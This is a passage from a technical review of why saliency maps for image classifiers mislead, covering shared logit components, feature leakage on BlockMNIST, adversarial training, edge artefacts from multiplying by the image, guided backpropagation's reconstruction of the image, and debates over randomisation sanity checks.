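$$\sigma(S_c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-S_c}}$$

The loss is then $-\log \sigma(S_c)$ for the correct class plus $-\log(1 - \sigma(S_k))$ for each of the others. Suppose the picture with the fence has the label "dog". With softmax, the loss is 0.31 both before and after we add $5v$ to the scores. With binary cross-entropy, the term for "cat" rises from about 9 to about 14, so training would remove the shared $5v$. Each logit also determines its class's probability by itself, so any pixel that affects the logit also affects the prediction.

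Gairola and colleagues trained probes with both losses on several versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network. DINO, MoCov2 and BYOL train a network on images without labels, and CLIP trains it on images paired with text. The table gives the grid scores for LRP maps.

| Frozen network | Softmax cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
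| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| Trained with labels | 9% | 32% |

The switch lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point for DINO, MoCov2 and BYOL. Localization also improved with integrated gradients and with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the effects of covering parts of the image. It improved for vision transformers too, by amounts that depended on the method. A method that passes relevance back through the attention layers rose from 34% to 50% on a transformer trained with labels, while two others gained 0.4 to 5.3 points across three transformers.

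Gradient times input and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on conventional networks. Gairola and colleagues attribute the gradient times input result to the noisy gradients of such networks. For Grad-CAM, they point to earlier evidence that it can focus on the background in networks trained without labels. On the ResNet-50 trained with labels, both methods did improve, gradient times input from 10% to 18% and Grad-CAM from 16% to 42%. Gradient times input also rose from 15% to 65% on a B-cos network, whose design makes the weights line up with the input and so gives cleaner maps. These results fit the explanation that noise hides the benefit, but the largest gains on conventional networks do not carry over to maps built directly from the gradient.

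The gains don't directly measure the shared component either. The two losses also produce different weights for each class, so the trained probes differ by more than a common vector. Oh and Noh ran a similar experiment and found much smaller effects. They gave frozen networks a second classification head, trained it with binary cross-entropy, and used it only to make maps. They then drew a box around the bright region and counted how often it matched the true box on ImageNet photographs. For Grad-CAM, this share rose from 49% to 59% with VGG16 but fell from 55% to 54% with ResNet-50. For plain class activation maps on ResNet-50, it rose from 61% to 63% when they set negative weights to zero, but dropped to 50% when they left those weights in.

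Part of the difference may come from the tests. A box test on photographs with one labelled object can rarely detect highlights on objects of other classes, while every grid contains eight such objects.

### How large is the shared component in ordinary networks?

The altered VGG19 and the two equivalent probes are constructed examples, so they prove that a large shared component is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one. Lerma and Lucas (2023) argue in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that two training runs could end with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients, because both would have the same loss. Their claim follows from the algebra, but they give no measured case.

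To measure the shared component, we have to decide where to draw the line between it and the rest of the logit. A natural choice is the average logit over all classes. Adding $\Delta w$ to every class's weights shifts the average weight vector $\bar{w}$ by $\Delta w$ and leaves each difference $w_c - \bar{w}$ alone. In the example, the dog map splits into an average part and a part specific to "dog":

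$$(4, 2, 4) = (3, 2.5, 4) + (1, -0.5, 0)$$

Adding $5v$ changes only the average part, which becomes $(3, 7.5, 4)$. The specific part shows, as the map did not, that the dog supports "dog", the cat counts against it, and the fence has no effect.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, showed how this average changes during training. The derivative of the softmax loss with respect to the weight of feature $k$ for class $c$ is $(P_c - y_c)\,h_k$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the $P_c$ and the $y_c$ sum to one, so these derivatives sum to zero over the classes. Stochastic gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of a feature's weights over the classes at its random starting value. Weight decay, which is commonly added and shrinks all weights slightly at every step, makes the sum fall exponentially towards zero.

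Kunin and colleagues confirmed this on a VGG16 network trained for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The measured sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.005, the formula implies that a sum halves about every 1,400 steps.

So the shared component should be small in a network trained this way. Even without weight decay, it is only the average of the random starting weights, and the average of 1,000 independent random numbers centred on zero is typically about 1/32 the size of a single one. This conclusion is about weights, as Kunin and colleagues did not examine maps.

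The size of the shared component also depends on the training procedure. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the steps for different classes no longer have to cancel. Gairola and colleagues trained their probes with Adam and without weight decay. Their softmax probes may therefore have ended up with a larger shared component than stochastic gradient descent would have left, which could account for some of the improvement with binary cross-entropy. Subtracting $\bar{w}$ from a trained softmax probe and repeating the grid test would show how much of the improvement this component explains.

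*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) tests maps from VGG16 and ResNet-50 before and after subtracting the average score of all classes at each location. Subtraction alone sometimes helped in the pointing game, but it could also bring out strong regions of evidence against the class, which made localization worse on another measure. Removing negative values as well improved localization substantially. If a large shared component were the main fault in these maps, subtracting it should have helped more reliably.

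The maps of two classes can look alike even when the average over all classes is small. Suppose the fence has a weight of 4 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and −8 for "teapot". The average is zero, so by this measure the fence contributes nothing to the shared component. But the fence is equally bright in the dog and cat maps, and the prediction depends on it because it helps rule out "teapot".

A component common to all classes cannot explain all the highlights outside the object, because some remain after the average map of all classes is subtracted. Setpal and Liu subtracted this average from the map of the correct class and measured how much of the remainder, ignoring signs, lay on the background. For a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, the share was 32% on ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds and 69% on a set of 15 ImageNet classes chosen because their surroundings strongly influence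 classifiers.

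## Why are places highlighted that hold no evidence in this image?

A gradient map can highlight a place that holds no evidence for any class, because the same place holds evidence in other images. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, named this effect feature leakage. To test for it, they built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was.

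### A digit and an uninformative patch

Each BlockMNIST image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, a standard dataset of digits, and this digit determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square with two diagonals, whatever the class. The digit is on top in about half of the images, chosen at random.

Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer. Both reached 99.99% accuracy on test images. Setting the null block to zero almost never changed the predicted class, yet the gradient maps highlighted both blocks. The result was the same with the digits 2 and 4, with 3 and 7, and with all ten digits as separate classes.

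In a second version, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit was always on top. Saliency maps for networks trained on these images highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. The null block contains the same lines in both versions, so the lines alone can't cause the highlight. The versions differ in whether the lower half of an image ever contains a digit.

The networks had learned which part of the image to use. When Shah and colleagues moved the digit to the bottom, the accuracy of the BlockMNIST-Top networks fell from 100% to about 55%, barely better than guessing. A ResNet can learn this even though its filters slide over the whole image, because convolutional networks can infer positions from the image's borders.

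A network trained on the original BlockMNIST has to respond to both halves of the image. If the digit is on top, the lower half holds no evidence, but adding a few pen strokes there would provide some. The gradient measures the effect of such small changes, so it is large in both halves. Shah and colleagues concede that this seems natural in hindsight, but they consider it misleading because a viewer will probably conclude that the square with the diagonals influenced the prediction.

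They also checked whether the stray highlights might be left over from the random initial weights. This is unlikely, because on four real image datasets the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them.

### Equal gradients wherever evidence can appear

Shah and colleagues proved that leakage can occur in a simplified dataset. Each input has $d$ blocks, and only one of them carries the signal:

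$$x = [\eta g_1, \; \ldots, \; y u^* + \eta g_j, \; \ldots, \; \eta g_d]$$

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $u^*$ is a fixed pattern of length 1, and each $g_i$ is random noise, which $\eta$ scales down. The position $j$ of the signal varies from input to input but always lies in the first half of the blocks, so the second half never holds evidence.

The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU units. If $\eta < 1/(10d)$, there is a max-margin classifier, one that keeps the lowest score for the correct label as high as possible, whose loss $\mathcal{L}$ has this gradient for every input:

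$$\left\| (\nabla_x \mathcal{L})_i \right\| = \begin{cases} c > 0 & \text{for } i \le d/2 \\ 0 & \text{for } i > d/2 \end{cases}$$

The gradient is equally large on every block that is informative in at least one input, and zero on blocks that are never informative. It therefore doesn't show which block holds the signal in the current input.

Shah and colleagues illustrated this with ten blocks of one number each and no noise. An input with the label $+1$ might then be $(0,0,1,0,0,0,0,0,0,0)$. Leaving out a constant factor, the classifier from their proof is

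$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(s + 1) - \text{ReLU}(1 - s), \qquad s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

The example has $s = 1$ and a score of 2. Raising any of the first five numbers by 0.1 lifts the score to 2.1, whether that number is the signal or one of the four zeros. Raising any of the last five has no effect. Shah and colleagues trained MLPs with 10,000 hidden units on this dataset. The MLPs classified every test input correctly and, as in the example, gave equal gradients to all five informative positions.

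A shared component cannot explain this result. The network has only one output, and the theorem is about the gradient of the loss, which shared components do not change.

However, the theorem guarantees only that one max-margin classifier leaks, and there may be others that do not. Earlier work shows that training leads to a max-margin classifier if it converges, but only for infinitely wide networks. The theorem does not cover deep networks, so the evidence for the ResNet-18 is experimental.

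In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) help explain why training would favour such a solution. They studied two-layer networks of finite width on data in which each class consists of several clusters with centres at right angles to one another. After a finite number of steps, gradient descent brings each hidden unit's weights close to an average of all the cluster centres of one class. It does not produce a network with a separate unit for each cluster, although such a network would be just as accurate and much harder to fool.

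Li and colleagues studied robustness and did not examine saliency maps. But the gradient through an averaging unit points towards all of its cluster centres at once, whichever one is present, which is the same pattern that leakage produces. Li and colleagues also proved that labelling each cluster separately makes the units specialise. The equivalent for BlockMNIST would be labels that give the digit's position as well as its class. Labels for all ten digits do not give its position, which fits the finding that leakage remained with ten classes.

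### Do other attribution methods leak too?

Shah and colleagues tried five more methods on BlockMNIST:

- integrated gradients
- LRP
- guided backpropagation
- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image
- occlusion, which covers small patches and records how the score changes

All five methods highlighted the null block as well as the digit, for both the MLP and the ResNet-18. In some ResNet-18 maps, LRP highlighted only the null block. On BlockMNIST-Top, the leakage disappeared for every method except LRP, which still highlighted the null block in the ResNet-18 maps. Shah and colleagues present these results as example images without leakage scores, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

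Using a reference therefore did not prevent leakage, either in integrated gradients or in occlusion, which compares the image with a partly covered copy.

The occlusion result also complicates the account of leakage. An occlusion map contains no gradients, so a highlight on the null block means that covering part of the block changed the class score. The change may have been small, since maps are usually rescaled for display, and blanking the whole block almost never changed the predicted class.

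In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) treat leakage as a fault of the network, which in their view uses the patch as part of its evidence. They edited the weights of one layer so that an image with the patch produced the same internal features as a cleaned version. With a single cleaned image, this lowered their leakage score by about a third, from 3.60 to 2.42, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.17% to 99.03%.

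### What adversarial training changes

In adversarial training, a network learns from images altered to raise its loss as much as possible within a fixed limit. An $\ell_\infty$ attack limits the change to each pixel, while an $\ell_2$ attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Shah and colleagues found that gradient maps of adversarially trained networks, which reached 99.99% accuracy, highlighted only the digit in BlockMNIST. The other attribution methods also stopped leaking, again except for LRP on the ResNet-18.

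The ten-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker may change each number by up to 0.35. Lowering the first five numbers by that amount turns the sum $s$ from 1 into −0.75, so the classifier that adds them up gives the wrong answer. A classifier that applies a threshold to each number separately does better:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \left[ \text{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \text{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1) \right]$$

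After the same attack, the signal contributes 0.95 and the other four numbers −0.05 each, so the score is 0.75 and the answer is still correct. On the original input, the four zeros are below the threshold, so they have no gradient and only the signal is highlighted. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to a classifier of this form, and prove that its gradient marks only the signal. They could not prove the conjecture, but when they trained an MLP with a budget of 0.35, its gradient highlighted only the signal.

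*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) tested networks' behaviour instead of their saliency maps, using MNIST digits with a letter "A" added as a distractor. Noise on the letter disturbed an ordinary ResNet-18 less than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

A numerical replication found a weaker effect on leakage. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, applied integrated gradients to BlockMNIST and took the Euclidean length of all attributions in the null block as the leakage score. They compared several ways of training:

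| Training | Leakage | Accuracy | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.66 | 99.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 3.32 | 99.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, repeated attack | 2.31 | 99.0% | 28% |
| Penalty on the gradient of one logit | 3.46 | 94.6% | 21% |
| Penalty on the gradient of the marginal density | 2.26 | 93.1% | 29% |

Adversarial training with a repeated attack, the kind Shah and colleagues used, reduced leakage by 37%, whereas their pictures suggest complete suppression. Part of this difference may arise because positive and negative attributions cannot cancel in the score. The penalty on one logit's gradient made the network more robust but hardly reduced leakage, so robustness alone is not enough to suppress it.

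Yang and colleagues propose the method in the last row. The marginal density is Srinivas and Fleuret's implicit density summed over all classes. The gradient of its logarithm is the average of the class gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. Any component shared by all the class gradients appears in full in this average, so the penalty may have reduced that component as well as leakage.

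Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a more general explanation for cleaner maps. They analysed a close variant of adversarial training for networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and the attack budget shrinks, training selects a classifier that balances low complexity against small gradients from among the most accurate ones. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the size of a gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and penalising this sum tends to push many entries to zero. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet, larger budgets gave sparser gradients.

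By one standard measure of sparsity, $\ell_2$ attacks did not have this effect. Yet leakage disappeared in Shah and colleagues' main BlockMNIST experiment, which used $\ell_2$ attacks, so general sparsity can't be the whole reason. In the ten-number example, both kinds of attack discourage leakage. If we scale both classifiers to give the example a score of 1, the summing classifier has a gradient of 1 at five positions for changes that lower the score, and the threshold classifier has a gradient of 1.5 at one. The summing classifier's gradient is larger both in the sum of its absolute values (5 versus 1.5) and in Euclidean length (2.2 versus 1.5).

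Adversarial training lowers accuracy on harder datasets. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, report that it fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. The maps became sparser, but they also changed more between similar images that gave almost the same network output.

### Testing maps by retraining

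For ordinary photographs, where nobody knows which pixels hold the evidence, Shah and colleagues devised DiffROAR, an extension of an earlier test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients and made two new datasets. One kept only the top $k$ percent of pixels in each image, the other only the bottom $k$ percent, and both set the remaining pixels to zero. They then trained a new network on each dataset:

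$$\text{DiffROAR} = \text{accuracy with top } k\% - \text{accuracy with bottom } k\%$$

A positive value means the highlighted pixels are more useful for classification than the dark ones. A random ranking of the pixels gives zero on average. The network was retrained because masked images are unlike its original training data.

| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR with standard training |
|---|---|---|
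| SVHN (house numbers) | MLP | Positive at every $k$ below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | MLP | About the same as a random ranking |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad groups) | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below 40% |

With adversarial training, the values were clearly positive on all four datasets, and larger budgets raised them further. On SVHN, where ordinary gradients had already passed, robust MLPs scored 10 to 30 percentage points higher at $k = 10\%$.

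A shared component does not explain the poor results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, because gradients of the loss also gave negative values there for $k$ below 30%. Leakage doesn't fully explain them either. If a map highlights every place where evidence can appear, its ranking should at worst be uninformative and give a value near zero, but a negative value means that the dark pixels were more useful. Leakage also doesn't explain why SVHN passed and Fashion MNIST failed, since both datasets show their objects near the centre.

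Retraining may distort the result. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask can reveal the class even if the remaining pixels do not. For example, the new network could learn to recognize a bird from a bird-shaped hole. This could raise the accuracy of the network retrained on the bottom pixels and push DiffROAR below zero. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros, but this does not rule out clues from the mask's shape. They also acknowledge that the test assumes the retrained network uses the same features as the original one.

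*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) concludes that established deletion tests on real images are all affected by either such clues or a mismatch between training and test images. It proposes training one network on images with deletions that depend on neither the map nor the label, then comparing each patch's attribution with the drop in output when that patch is missing. Researchers still use remove-and-retrain tests, though. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, reports one on CIFAR-10.

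## Why do image edges light up whichever class is chosen?

Some saliency maps look like line drawings of the image. They trace the dog, the cat and the fence alike, and barely change when the viewer picks another class. Three mechanisms can produce this. Gradient times input and similar methods multiply the map by the image, which copies the image's edges into the result. Convolutional filters compare neighbouring pixels, so their masks change at edges. Some methods, such as guided backpropagation, alter the backward pass so that it rebuilds part of the image.

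### Multiplying by the picture

Take a row of six pixels with a white stripe on a black background, and two gradients made of random numbers:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient A | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Gradient B | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| A times image | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B times image | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

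The gradients are unrelated to each other and to the stripe. Both products are zero outside the stripe and non-zero inside it, so a map of either product's absolute values shows a sharply bordered stripe. Only the signs show that this resemblance is accidental, because they agree at just one of the three pixels. If A and B were the gradients for two classes, a viewer would probably conclude that both classes depend on the stripe.

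Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did the same with real images, multiplying them by random vectors. They found that the image's structure dominated the product, especially for handwritten digits and other images in which most pixels are zero. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that the multiplication carries the image's patterns into the map and makes maps look similar whatever the network's weights are. Integrated gradients can have the same effect because it multiplies by the difference between the image and a reference.

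### The colour that disappears

Any pixel with the value 0 gets a score of 0 from this multiplication, like the black ball on a white background. Brocki and Chung built a dataset in which all the evidence gets a score of 0. They put a black square on 2,000 of 4,000 ImageNette photographs, chosen at random so that only the square could indicate the class. They then trained a small convolutional network to detect the square, and it was right on 99.8% of test images.

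Brocki and Chung made the maps with Rectified Gradients, a relative of guided backpropagation. At each ReLU, this method passes a signal back only if the signal times the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. At the end, it multiplies the result by the image, which made every score inside the black squares zero. When they left out this multiplication, the maps highlighted the squares. They found a similar effect on photographs of faces, using a network that encodes faces instead of classifying them. The map for "eyeglasses" left dark sunglasses blank and highlighted the area around them.

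Rescaling the pixel values changes which colour disappears from the map but does not solve the problem. Many classifiers take values between −0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0 to 255. Black is then −0.5 and can appear in the map, but the middle grey that used to be 127.5 becomes 0 and disappears. Brocki and Chung showed this with a ResNet-50 and photographs of great grey owls, whose plumage is close to that grey. A viewer therefore can't tell from a dark patch in the map whether the classifier ignored that part of the photograph.

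### Small filters respond to contrast

Edges can also appear without any multiplication by the image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides a single filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the derivative of its output $\ell$ with respect to a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p,\,q} w_{pq} \, m_{i+p,\,j+q}$$

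where $p$ and $q$ each run from −1 to 1, $w_{pq}$ are the filter's weights, and each $m$ is 1 if the ReLU at that position is open and 0 if it is closed. The pixel's brightness affects the gradient only through the gates around it. In a uniform region all the gates are in the same state, so all the pixels have the same gradient. At an edge the pattern of gates changes, and the gradient changes with it.

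A row of pixels makes this concrete. Let the filter compute twice a pixel's value minus the value of its right-hand neighbour, and let the row continue at the same brightness beyond both ends:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gate | open | open | closed | open | open | open |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

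Each pixel contributes to its own output with weight 2 and to its left-hand neighbour's output with weight −1. The gradient is 1 on both the dark and bright sides and differs only at the border between them.

This network is an easy case because it adds up all its outputs with the same positive weight. A classifier gives them both positive and negative weights, which can turn the pattern into noise. Adebayo and colleagues therefore only suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. Training gives another reason to expect edges. Filters in the first layer usually learn to detect them, and Nie and colleagues point out that a patch without edges will therefore probably fail to get through that layer. Closed gates pass no gradient back, so smooth areas such as sky tend to stay dark in the map for every class.

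### How guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

Guided backpropagation gives much clearer outlines than the plain gradient because, as Nie and colleagues showed, it partly copies the image. Their proof starts with a network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a linear layer that produces the logits. All its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

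Let $y$ be one patch of the image, $w_i$ the filters, and $V_i$ the weight that connects filter $i$ at this patch to the chosen class. The two methods send these signals back to the patch:

$$\text{gradient: } \sum_{i:\, w_i^T y > 0} V_i \, w_i \qquad\qquad \text{guided: } \sum_{i:\, w_i^T y > 0} \max(V_i, 0) \, w_i$$

1. The forward mask keeps only the filters that responded to the patch, those with $w_i^T y > 0$.
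2. All of these filters point to the same side as the patch. When we average many of them, their sideways parts cancel, and what remains points along the patch itself. Counting the masked filters as zeros, the average is $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$.
3. Guided backpropagation removes the filters with a negative $V_i$. The remaining weights are positive, so the sum is roughly the average from step 2 times a positive number. This is a scaled copy of the patch.
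4. The method does this for every patch and adds the copies together in their original places, which gives back the picture.

Choosing another class changes which filters have positive weights, but with enough filters their average hardly changes. The plain gradient differs at step 3, where its weights are negative as often as positive, so the filters cancel one another and the result is random noise.

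Suppose a patch is $(1, 0)$ and three filters respond to it: $(1, 0)$, $(0.7, 0.7)$ and $(0.7, -0.7)$. Their weights are 1, −1 and 1 for "dog" and −1, 1 and −1 for "cat". The gradients are then exact opposites, $(1, -1.4)$ and $(-1, 1.4)$. Guided backpropagation instead gives $(1.7, -0.7)$ and $(0.7, 0.7)$, both of which point partly in the patch's direction. With hundreds of filters, the second components would nearly cancel within each sum, so both results would look like the patch.

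DeconvNet has no forward mask, so it averages over all the filters, including those that did not respond. That average is zero, and in the simple network DeconvNet also produces noise. Max-pooling acts as an imperfect substitute for the mask, because the unit with the largest value in its neighbourhood has usually responded to its patch. Nie and colleagues think this imperfection may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet's pictures.

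Even guided backpropagation copies the image imperfectly. Step 2 divides each patch by its length $\lVert y \rVert$, so faint patches appear in the map about as strongly as bright ones, and the whole map matches the image only if the patches have similar lengths. The averaging also needs many filters relative to the size of each filter. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that roughly a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected network needs far more units because each one covers the whole image, and even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

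In a trained network the reconstruction is partial. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG16 up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they included more trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the guided map. Adding trained weights for the last, fully connected layers made almost no difference, although those layers turn features into classes. They also changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, while the guided and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

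Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended the analysis to Rectified Gradients and positive-only LRP, which also remove negative terms during the backward pass. They proved that the weights need not follow a normal distribution, as long as all directions are equally likely. In VGG16, random weights from another distribution with this property reproduced the image about as well as normally distributed ones. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which make some directions more likely than others, did clearly worse.

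### Randomising the weights and the labels

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness using a fixed formula, with no training and no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and some of the images looked strikingly similar. A viewer who sees a bird's outline in a saliency map may take it for an explanation of the label "bird", but the edge detector draws the same outline without using any labels.

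"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of which maps depend on the network. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones in steps, from the class scores towards the pixels, and compares the map after each step with the original. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The label test used the small datasets MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

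| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changed | Map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map broke into separate pieces |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Outlines stayed, signs changed | Outlines stayed, signs changed |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit stayed highlighted |

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the maps kept the signs of their values, as it did in the row with the stripe. With absolute values, the pixel ranking stayed similar after several steps of randomisation, but with signs, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

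Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that most resembled the edge detector's, and they were also the least sensitive to the tests. Adebayo and colleagues describe a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The trained network's guided backpropagation map was practically indistinguishable from that of a network with entirely random weights.

Part of the result for guided backpropagation came from a bug in the original code, which kept the maps identical even when the early layers were randomised. Sixt and colleagues confirmed the bug, but in their corrected version the maps still did not change when the last layer of VGG16 was randomised. They also found that several other methods fail the weight test, including DeconvNet, Rectified Gradients and positive-only LRP. Of the tested methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed. It sends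 back differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions mix.

A saliency map can pass the test and still show edges. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad's map changes a great deal under randomisation but becomes a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. This fits the explanation based on small filters, since a random network still has local filters and gates.

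### What do the randomisation tests prove?

Critics accept that a map should depend on the network, but dispute what these comparisons show. Sundararajan and Taly showed in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the weight test if the maps keep their signs, as Binder, Weber and colleagues recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). The method's apparent failure therefore came largely from how people displayed and compared the maps.

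Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between trained and random networks' maps to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should highlight the digit and a random network may do so too. The two maps can then look alike even if the saliency method is sensitive to the network. ImageNet photographs cause a milder form of the problem, since many show one centred object.

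They designed tasks in which the right map should look different from a random network's map:

- They deleted the lower half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit.
- They joined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from the same group of five classes, so the other picture never mattered.

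In all three cases, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the last two cases, both it and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object. In the espresso example, the maps highlighted both pictures for a random network and for an ordinary pretrained one, but only the espresso for the network trained for the task.

These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network, but they do not show that it distinguishes between classes. The baboon was irrelevant to every label in the task, so training could teach the convolutional layers to filter it out. This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' observation that the background disappears. A harder test would use an image with an espresso and a banana, both possible labels. If the reconstruction argument is right, the highlight should hardly move when we switch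 between the two classes.

Binder and colleagues object to using the tests to rank methods, partly because noisy maps score well. A method's score is higher when its maps before and after randomisation have less in common, as measured by structural similarity. Two unrelated noise patterns score close to the optimum, so a method that ignored the network and produced new noise each time would do extremely well. Plain gradients are noisy, which helps them in this comparison.

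They also argue that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful map must leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strongly active features also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed the same neuron through random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their formula, if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Residual connections preserve even more of the network's behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the logits still correlated with the original ones.

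They also compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by blurring the highest-scoring patches and measuring how much the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the order in the weight test. But this test may give better scores to maps that follow edges, because blurring mainly removes edges and texture. The comparison did not include a plain edge detector, so we can't tell how much of guided backpropagation's success depends on the network.

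Zheng and colleagues dispute the role of strong activations. They ran the backward pass from only the strongest 10% of a layer's active units, then from only the weakest 10%. In the higher layers of VGG16, both gave the same map as the full method. They attribute the insensitivity to reconstruction instead, since random weights still average out to a copy of the image. To test this, they deleted most of the top layers' weights rather than randomising them, keeping, for example, only 0.25% of the inputs to a linear layer. The maps then lost much of their content, as expected if the copy depends on averaging many filters. Guided maps can therefore change when the top layers change, but this alone does not make them informative about the class.

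The weight test is still in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it among the measures of faithfulness, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes a newer version that measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is randomized, instead of how similar the two maps are. This should give lower scores to maps that were noisy from the start. Sarpong and Commey still use guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails such checks.

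Binder and colleagues recommend treating the result as a yes-or-no answer. A map that stays the same when the weights change can't explain what those weights contribute, but one that changes may be either faithful or just noisy.

### When is an edge highlight right?

Edges can help identify the class. The digits 0 and 1 are both white on black and differ only in shape, so a map that highlights their strokes may be right for a digit classifier. But a random network gives a similar map, so the map provides little evidence of what the trained network uses, even if the highlight is correct.

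Whether highlighted edges help explain how a photograph was classified depends on whether the classifier relies on shape. Sixt and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Geirhos and colleagues, who found that networks trained on ImageNet respond more to texture than to shape. The networks classified a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant as "elephant". Guided backpropagation and similar methods tend to highlight contours even when the classification depends on texture, which would mislead a viewer.

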